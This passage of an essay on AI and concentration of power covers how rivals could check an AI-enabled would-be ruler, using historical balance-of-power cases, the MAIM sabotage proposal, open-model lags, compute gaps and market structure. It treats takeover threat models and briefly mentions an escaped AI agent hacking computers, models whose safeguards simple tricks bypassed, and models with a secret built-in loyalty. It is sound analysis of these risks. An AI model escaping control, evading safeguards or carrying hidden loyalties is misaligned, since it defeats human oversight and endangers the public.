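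Qin also relied on lies and bribes. In 312 BC it offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory if he broke his alliance with Qi. He broke it, but Qin gave him only six *li*. In revenge he launched two badly planned attacks on Qin, and lost both while Qi did nothing to help. In 247 BC an alliance under a single general, from Wei, drove Qin's forces back to the Yellow River. Qin bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne, and his king dismissed him. The states never formed another effective alliance, and between 230 and 221 BC Qin conquered all six of its rivals, one after another.

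Disunity inside the threatened states therefore hurt them as much as disunity between them. An alliance of six governments contains many ministers and generals, and Qin needed to corrupt only a few. An alliance against an AI-enabled ruler would have the same weakness, and he might also be able to compromise the AI systems that advise its members.

### Europe's less efficient conquerors

No European ruler managed what Qin did. Hui agrees that European states balanced more effectively, but she also thinks their would-be conquerors were much worse at conquest. France and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries, borrowed at ruinous rates and sold public offices. Their soldiers mutinied when the money ran out, and the men who bought offices kept much of the revenue. Such states could win battles against weaker neighbours but could rarely hold and tax the territory they won.

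Revolutionary France introduced conscription, national taxes and promotion by merit, and Napoleon then came close to uniting Europe. But France's reforms were new and alarming, whereas Qin had improved on methods its neighbours already used. Napoleon also depended on allies, who supplied half of the 600,000 troops he took into Russia in 1812. These allies could change sides, and Britain had the money to encourage them.

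Other scholars credit Europe's mountains and seas for its balance of power. Hui replies that Qin also had to cross mountain ranges and great rivers. If she is right, Europe's balance lasted in large part because the states that tried to overturn it were inefficient. A state with AI soldiers and officials would have fewer of these problems, since the soldiers would not mutiny over pay and the officials would not embezzle taxes.

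### Why a state may attack before it falls behind

Even if threatened states resist, they may do so by starting a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have shared. One of his answers is the commitment problem that arises when one state is growing stronger.

For example, suppose two states share a region that yields 10 a year, and both value each year's income at 90 per cent of the same income a year earlier. The whole region is then worth 100. The winner of a war would take all of it, and fighting would cost each side 10. This year the older power has a 70 per cent chance of winning, so war is worth 60 to it and 20 to its rival. A permanent split that gave the older power 65 and its rival 35 would leave both better off than war.

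But suppose the rival's new weapons will cut the older power's chance of winning to 40 per cent next year. War will then be worth 50 to the rival, so it will no longer accept 35. It would leave the older power at most 50, which is worth 45 today. Even if the rival also hands over all of this year's income, peace is worth at most 55 to the older power, so it attacks now. It may attack even if the rival's present leaders are entirely peaceful, because they cannot bind themselves or their successors.

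The speed of the change matters a great deal. If the older power's chance of winning fell only from 70 to 67 per cent, war next year would still be worth 57 to it, or about 51 today. The rival could add this year's income and make peace worth about 61, just enough to prevent an attack. Robert Powell argues more generally in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that bargains break down when power shifts faster than the rising side can compensate the other. An intelligence explosion could shift power very quickly.

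Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states have private information about their strength and reasons to exaggerate it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that AI would make this problem worse, because nobody can count AI ability as they count planes or missiles. Each side might expect to win, and one might enter a war without knowing that hackers had already compromised its weapons.

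Fear of decline doesn't always lead to an attack. In the early 1960s the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not do so. In 1914 German generals worried that Russia would complete its rearmament by about 1917. Historians still argue about how far this fear pushed Germany towards war.

### The proposal to deter by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want states to use this fear to restrain one another. Under the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, no nuclear power attacks another because the victim would strike back. In their AI version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states sabotage any rival's project to gain sole control of superintelligence before it succeeds, so a state that expects sabotage has little reason to try.

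They argue that rivals would have a motive to act whether or not the project went well. If the state lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger. If it kept control, it might be able to find every nuclear submarine and missile launcher, or build a missile defence that no retaliation could get through. The sabotage could range from a covert cyberattack that spoils a training run to a missile strike on a data centre. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position. To make it more stable, they suggest that states tell one another in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

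Sabotage has an advantage over the war in the example because the older power could cancel next year's shift without fighting over the whole region.

Detection is difficult, though. A data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one answering customers' questions. Suppose one large project in 20 is a bid for dominance, and that spies identify 90 per cent of these bids but also raise false alarms over 10 per cent of ordinary projects. Only about a third of their alarms would be real. A state that attacked after every alarm would mostly hit ordinary projects, and a rival that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to hold back. Inspecting data centres would reduce these errors only if inspectors could see what the computers were doing. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That seems optimistic, because so far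 the companies that built the most advanced models have also sold them to the public.

Sabotage is also hard to time because an AI project, unlike a missile launch, can advance in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. A rival may look like the aggressor if it acts early, but may be too late if it waits for proof. Sabotage may also gain very little time. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, and Iraq responded with a larger and more secret nuclear programme. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed around a thousand Iranian centrifuges in 2009–10, and Iran soon replaced them. Defenders of MAIM can answer that even a few months' delay matters if the two sides use it to negotiate, and that a state could repeat a cheap cyberattack. The two sides could also reduce uncertainty about when to act by agreeing in advance on signs that would justify sabotage, such as AI systems taking over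 most of the research at a very large project.

The greatest danger is escalation. A government may not accept that an attack on its data centres was only meant to restore a balance. Starting with deniable cyberattacks and keeping data centres away from cities would lower the risk. But Katzke and Futerman point out that a non-nuclear attack might be more likely because it seems less likely to provoke full retaliation. The lower risk of retaliation also makes the threat of such an attack more believable.

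States might have less reason to run these risks than Hendrycks and his co-authors suppose. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. If he is right, a country with nuclear weapons could survive a rival's lead. But its leaders would have to believe this, and they might not in a crisis.

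MAIM would also do little to protect citizens whose own ruler seizes power. Foreign governments would attack a project that threatened them, but they would have much less reason to risk war over a president who used ordinary military AI only against his opponents at home. Some might welcome his being occupied with domestic opponents.

### What foreign rivalry does at home

People who want the United States to race for superintelligence assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that these same assumptions make a race self-defeating. The winner would have to avoid a war with rivals who see what it is doing, keep control of an AI that can defeat great powers, and then preserve its own democracy while a few people command that AI.

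They therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The following invented payoffs to one state illustrate this.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 7 | 4 |

Racing while the rival holds back is worth less to a state than mutual restraint, because dangers remain after a victory. With these numbers, a state holds back if it thinks its rival is more than 57 per cent likely to do the same. Reliable inspections could give it that confidence.

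But these are payoffs for a country, and its leader's may differ. Victory would concentrate power, which makes it less attractive to citizens but could make it more attractive to a leader who ends up with that power. If racing alone is worth 12 to him, he does better by racing, whatever the rival does. He would then be in a prisoner's dilemma even though his country is not, and he could tell the public that the foreign threat leaves him no choice. Cooperation between states out of self-interest therefore depends partly on whether legislators and courts can stop a leader who would benefit from a race.

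Secrecy makes it harder for them to do so. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed well over 100,000 people, but most did not know what they were making. Congress paid for it without a public debate, and only a few members knew its purpose. Harry Truman received his first full briefing in April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president. The United States remained a democracy, and in 1946 Congress put nuclear research under a civilian commission. But the bomb could not run a police force or replace an army's soldiers. A superintelligence might do both, and a secret project staffed mostly by AI would have far fewer people who could object or tell outsiders about it.

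In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. If such a program merged AI companies, it would replace several organisations that can expose one another with one under a single chain of command. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to win. But according to the paper, China does not so far appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If that is right, Americans could give up domestic checks to win a race that their main rival has not fully joined.

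Foreign threats don't always concentrate power. An emperor's threat made Genoa's clans cooperate, and governments that needed human soldiers sometimes gave them the vote.

Some secrecy is also reasonable, because a stolen model could help a foreign dictator. A government can limit the harm secrecy does to oversight by giving security clearance to a group of legislators, judges and inspectors who do not answer to the head of state. If it opens its data centres to foreign inspectors under a treaty, it will have little excuse for excluding domestic inspectors.

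### Rivals who divide the spoils

Rivalry among strong states can protect them from one another without protecting anyone else. In the late eighteenth century, Prussia, Russia and Austria each wanted to stop the others from growing too strong, and they kept a balance of power by dividing Poland among themselves until no Polish state remained.

The partition of Africa followed the same logic on a much larger scale. European states controlled roughly a tenth of the continent in 1870 and about nine-tenths by 1914, when only Ethiopia and Liberia remained independent. Competition sped up the conquest because each government seized some territory mainly to keep it from the others. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, fourteen governments, none of them African, agreed on rules for trade and for new claims on the coast.

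European powers drew most of Africa's colonial borders outside the Berlin Conference, many of them through agreements between two rivals. In 1890 Germany gave up several claims in East Africa and accepted British control of Zanzibar in exchange for the North Sea island of Heligoland. In 1898 French and British forces confronted each other at Fashoda on the Nile. France withdrew, and the two governments agreed on a boundary the next year. Leopold II of Belgium obtained the Congo partly because each great power preferred a weak king there to a rival power. The balance of power kept these states from fighting each other over Africa, but it gave Africans no say in who would rule them.

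Outsiders can sometimes exploit a rivalry between states, as Ethiopia did. Emperor Menelik II bought modern rifles from several European countries, and in 1896 his army defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa. But he already ruled a large state with its own army, and few other African rulers could obtain as many weapons. In 1890 the colonial powers had also agreed to restrict firearm sales across much of Africa, as part of a treaty against the slave trade.

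Advanced AI could produce a similar arrangement. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the great powers share an interest in keeping AI chips from terrorists and small pariah states. There is a good case for this, given the danger of engineered viruses. But if two or three governments alone decide who may have powerful AI, they could also keep it from peaceful countries that might one day want to refuse their demands. To those countries, this would be a joint takeover, even if the governments in charge distrusted one another.

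### The United States and China in late 2026

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Axios reported that, after a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a new dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Such a channel could help prevent an accidental war, for example by letting one side explain that an escaped AI agent, not its army, had broken into the other's computers.

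Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

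Even if both governments keep such a promise, it would do more to prevent accidents than power grabs, because it does not specify which humans must be involved. A president who personally approved every order to a robot army would satisfy it, even though his generals and officials would have lost the chance to refuse.

Meanwhile the United States tightened its limits on chips. Chinese developers had been avoiding import restrictions by using advanced Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains that a rule in force since 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to chips abroad entirely.

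The rule could prolong the American lead, making it less likely that an autocracy overtakes the democracies. It might also give American developers time for safety work, if they chose to do it. But it gives China's leaders more reason to fear being weaker next year, and to respond with espionage, sabotage or a crash programme to make their own chips. A deal that both governments could check would make those responses easier to prevent. In early December Congress was considering stricter chip controls, and the two governments had published no common limit on military AI that either could accuse the other of breaking.

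## How close and how independent the rivals are

In late 2026 the best Chinese AI models were a few months behind the best American ones. That may be close enough to keep prices low but too far behind to stop a takeover. A rival can check a would-be ruler only if it is nearly as strong as he is and he cannot switch it off. A company two months behind him could do little to stop him if all its models ran in his data centres.

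### How far behind the open models are

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones shows how soon anyone can download a model as capable as the leaders' models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched each open model's score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, led by then with 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

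A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the next open release. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It also fell further behind quickly on a separate index from the same testing firm, Artificial Analysis. On 23 October it was three points behind the top closed model and ahead of several others (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By 4 December it trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

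The research group Epoch AI uses its own index. Its *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The gap in May was 8 points, roughly the difference Epoch AI estimates between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

For a power grab, hacking ability matters more than a general score. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports mid-2026 tests of models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. The simulated networks had no active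 defenders. The institute may have slightly underrated the open models because it did not try to get the most out of them.

GLM-5.3 came next, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that its cyber capabilities matched those of the leading closed models six to seven months earlier. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compare it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months before and given only to selected defenders. Both models can build complete attacks without human help, but simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of tests. Anthropic sells a competing product and has an interest in making open models look dangerous. Epoch AI, which has no such interest, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into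 working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

These lags depend a good deal on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the larger figure is probably closer to the truth for unfamiliar work such as seizing a country.

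### The leaders and their unreleased models

The leading closed developers are closer to one another than to most of their followers. In Epoch AI's data to May 2026, the best models of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored 159, 157, 156 and 155, each with a margin of error more than ten points wide, so their order is uncertain. The order can also change fast. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead when Korinek and Vipra first described the market in September 2023. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4, and users comparing answers would have preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55 per cent of the time.

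All these comparisons leave out models that a company uses but has not released, such as Anthropic's three. Raschka notes that developers may have reached a given score earlier in private. If a leader finishes each model three months before selling it and a follower releases its models at once, a public lag of three months is a real lag of six. If all the leaders hold back their best models for about the same length of time, the public figures may still be right about the gaps between them, but they understate the leaders' lead over everyone else.

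### China's shortage of chips

A country can have models nearly as good as its rival's and still be able to run far fewer copies of them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to virtual employees, whose number depends on computing power, and put US capacity at about ten times China's. According to a more recent Epoch AI count, reported by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. On Epoch AI's figures, even if China stole the best American model, it could run only about one copy for every seven in the United States.

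Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite pictures of one of China's largest AI sites to estimate how much heat its rooftop cooling equipment could remove, and therefore how much power its computers could draw. Combining this with figures for Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest American site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. China's own chip industry is unlikely to close the gap soon, since Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

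Counts of chips by country leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that relies on the South China Morning Post, put this rented capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, about twelve times the Horinger site, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast came out a few weeks before the American rule that requires licences for such rentals. If the rule works, China will be a good deal weaker than the forecast implies.

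Planned spending also suggests a wide gap. Brookings, the Washington think tank, compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion in AI over three years with plans by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to spend a combined $650 billion in one year.

### What a three-month lead could become

Small lags would matter much more if AI took over AI research. Suppose the leader is three months ahead when this happens, and its research then runs ten times faster. In the three months the rival needs to reach the same point, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in thirty months at the old pace. If the rival's research then speeds up just as much, it is still three months behind, but that lag now amounts to ten times as much progress as before.

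The rival may also copy some of what the leader does. Let *L* be the lead in months, *s* the speed-up and *c* the share of the leader's new progress that the rival copies as it happens. The rival then advances by 1 + *cs* old-pace months every month, and by the time it automates its own research the leader is ahead by

*Ls* / (1 + *cs*).

The table gives this gap for a lead of three months.

| Speed-up | No copying | Rival copies a tenth | Rival copies half |
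|---|---|---|---|
| **3 times** | 9 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| **10 times** | 30 months | 15 months | 5 months |
| **30 times** | 90 months | 23 months | 6 months |

If the rival copies nothing, the gap grows in proportion to the speed-up, but copying caps it at *L*/*c*, however fast research becomes. A rival that copies half of the leader's progress stays within six months of the leader, and one that copies a tenth stays within thirty months. The model is crude, since a rival might not understand what it copies, but it suggests that preventing a runaway lead depends at least as much on how ideas spread as on how close the rivals were at the start.

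Ideas spread when researchers change jobs, companies publish their methods, spies steal models or developers distil a rival's model by training on its answers. A leading company that kept its best model to itself would prevent distillation, which is another argument for Cotra's rule that companies should have to sell what they use.

Policy towards China could have the opposite effect. Anthropic argues in its scenarios for 2028 that democracies can secure a commanding lead if they restrict China's access to chips and disrupt Chinese distillation of American models. This could reduce the danger from Beijing. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the same measures would leave everyone outside the leading American companies further behind.

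### Would the lead widen or fade?

The example assumes that research stays exactly ten times faster, which is unlikely. Each improvement might make the next one easier, because better AI does better research, or harder, because researchers find the easy ideas first.

Suppose the speed-up halves every month. The leader makes 10 months of progress in the first month, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third, so it is 17.5 months ahead when the rival starts on the same path. Three months later the gap is about 2 months. If the speed-up doubles every month instead, the leader is 70 months ahead when the rival starts and 560 months ahead three months after that.

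Economists express the difference as the number of times software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. If the number is above one, progress can accelerate without new chips, and if it is below one, progress slows. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden think the number may well start above one and fall as software nears its limits. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. Much of this rests on their judgement, because nobody has yet observed fully automated research.

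The main objection is that AI researchers need computing power for experiments, and a million of them would have to share the same machines. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), tested this with data on the staff and computing budgets of four developers from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their analysis, researchers could easily make up for a shortage of computing power. In another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they could hardly do so. The sample is small, and the two versions give opposite answers on whether limited computing power would hold AI researchers back.

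If experiments limit progress, that bottleneck would not necessarily protect anyone, because the advantage would go to whoever has the most chips, and a few companies have most of them.

The evidence to late 2026 does not settle whether the leading developer is pulling away from its rivals. AI already writes most of the code at some leading developers, and Bogaart and colleagues report that Fable 5.2 scored higher than expected from an earlier trend. Yet the best open model was only about three months behind, so no publicly known model was far ahead. If progress is speeding up, however, three months is a larger gap in ability than it was a year earlier.

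Even a temporary lead could be dangerous. In the first example above, the lead peaks at 17.5 months, and the leader knows it will soon be gone. Someone who wanted to seize power would have a strong reason to act at the peak.

### Does the AI industry tend towards monopoly?

Even without an intelligence explosion, ordinary economics might leave one company in charge. An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and $5 billion a year to run for all its users. One company can serve everybody for $15 billion in the first year. If two companies each train a model and take half the users, they spend $25 billion in total.

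The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has this structure. They add that a company with more users collects more data, which it uses to build a better model and attract still more users. They want governments to act before one firm gets too far ahead to catch, perhaps by regulating prices or funding a public competitor. Korinek and Vipra also think the market tends to concentrate, partly because one general model can serve many purposes and partly because the companies that own the computers can favour their own AI. They warn that if AI came to do all cognitive work, the market for AI "would be the entire economy", and whoever dominated that market would gain power far beyond business.

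Goldstein and Salib think the comparison with railways fails because AI models go out of date quickly. Performance improves slowly with spending, so a follower can spend far less and lose only a little. If a tenfold increase in training cut a model's errors by a fifth, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would make only a quarter more errors. Better methods also keep lowering the cost of reaching a given level of performance. They argue that developers now improve models mainly through practice in virtual environments, which engineers can build without data from a billion users. They would leave the industry alone for now, since the hope of some market power encourages companies to innovate.

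The point about data is already in some doubt. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may pull ahead in at least one area by training their models directly on users' feedback. If that works in many areas, having more users will again help a company improve its models.

Goldstein and Salib have the stronger argument about prices so far. But a rival six months behind can hold down the leader's prices and still be unable to stop it from staging a coup. Fast followers therefore reduce the risk of an economic monopoly more than the risk of a decisive advantage.

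### Who depends on whom

The leading developers also own parts of one another and rent one another's machines. Microsoft had invested close to $14 billion in OpenAI by November 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, and when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft said it held about 27 per cent of the company. Amazon had by then invested $8 billion in Anthropic. Google owned 14 per cent of Anthropic in early 2025, according to court documents, but had no voting rights or board seat. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $5 billion and $10 billion respectively in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

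| Developer (end of 2025) | Investors that also supplied it | Where its AI ran |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Nvidia | Data centres of Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google and others |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia | Mainly data centres of Amazon and Google |
| Google | None | Its own data centres |
| xAI | Nvidia | Mainly its own data centres |

Some of these suppliers competed directly with their customers. In 2025, OpenAI listed Google among the companies that run ChatGPT's computing, and that October Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million of Google's AI chips.

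A company can own a stake in a rival without controlling it. Google's stake in Anthropic carried no voting rights, and a company that invests in two rivals may only be spreading its risk. But US Federal Trade Commission staff studied three of these partnerships and reported in January 2025 that some cloud companies had received rights to be consulted, access to sensitive technical information, and commitments that the developer would spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. A partner with that access could learn a good deal about a rival's plans.

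The supplier's power can also protect the public. If the head of Anthropic tried to seize control of a country, Amazon and Google could cut off his access to their computers within hours, faster than any court could act. The danger is greater if the person seeking power runs the supplier.

The number of separate companies falls again further up the supply chain. Google and Amazon design their own chips to avoid relying on Nvidia, but TSMC makes the most advanced chips for all three. If TSMC stopped work, every leading American developer would eventually suffer, but chips already in data centres would keep running for years. TSMC therefore has much less power over a month-long takeover than a cloud company does.

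### Shareholders in common

Even companies that have no deals with each other can have the same large investment funds as shareholders. In 2025 Vanguard and BlackRock were among the biggest shareholders of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia.

Economists have worried for decades that common ownership of rival companies weakens competition. Suppose a company can spend $10 billion on a better model that will earn it $15 billion and cost its rival $12 billion. A shareholder with 10 per cent of the first company and nothing in the second gains $500 million from the project. One with 10 per cent of both loses $700 million, and would like the companies to compete less. Miguel Antón and colleagues argued in 2023 that common owners can bring this about without instructing anyone, by leaving managers' pay only loosely tied to their own company's results.

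The best-known evidence on common ownership comes from airlines. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, found that it raised American ticket prices by 3 to 7 per cent on the average route. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) found no such effect in the same industry. The original measure combines the airlines' ownership with their market shares on each route, and in their analysis the market shares produced the result. For breakfast cereals, Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson (2021) found that prices were more consistent with companies pursuing only their own profits than with companies serving their common owners.

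Common ownership probably has even less effect on AI. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, so index funds could not make either company slow down. Spending of $650 billion a year also suggests that competition has not relaxed. If the theory did apply, companies with the same owners would race less, but they would also have less reason to expose one another.

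### How many independent rivals are left?

Shared dependencies can greatly reduce the protection that several rivals provide. Suppose three companies each have an even chance of stopping a would-be ruler. If they are fully independent, all three fail 12.5 per cent of the time. Now suppose they all rent computing from one cloud company, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it sides with him and shuts them all down. The chance that nobody stops him rises to about 39 per cent, so the three companies give about as much protection as 1.4 independent ones. If the chance that the cloud company sides with him is only 10 per cent, they give about as much protection as 2.2 independent ones.

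No one can calculate this number for the real industry. A rough count starts with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, and treats China's developers as a single additional rival because one government can give orders to all of them. The total depends on who is trying to seize power.

| Who seeks power | What he could cut off | Rivals left |
|---|---|---|
| Head of OpenAI | Little that the others need | 2 to 4 |
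| Head of Google | Much of Anthropic's computing and some of OpenAI's | 1 to 4 |
| American president | Contracts, export licences and perhaps whole companies | 0 to 5 |

The low figures leave out any rival that might be too weak, too dependent or unwilling to act, and the high figures assume that all of them resist. Google and Anthropic are close enough to OpenAI to matter if its head tried to seize power. Anthropic counts against the head of Google only if it could move its work to Amazon or Microsoft in time. The four American companies count against a president only if courts and officials let them refuse, and China's government might prefer to make a deal. The ranges are wide because most of the contracts are secret and nobody has tested how fast a developer could change suppliers in an emergency. They also assume that the leading developers stay level, and all three would fall to zero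 if one developer gained a decisive advantage.

Open-weight models could raise the low figures a little. AISI points out that a developer cannot change or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. A court or newspaper with its own computers could keep using one even after every supplier had cut off its service. But the model would be months behind the plotter's, and its users would have to trust that whoever trained it had not built in a secret loyalty of their own.
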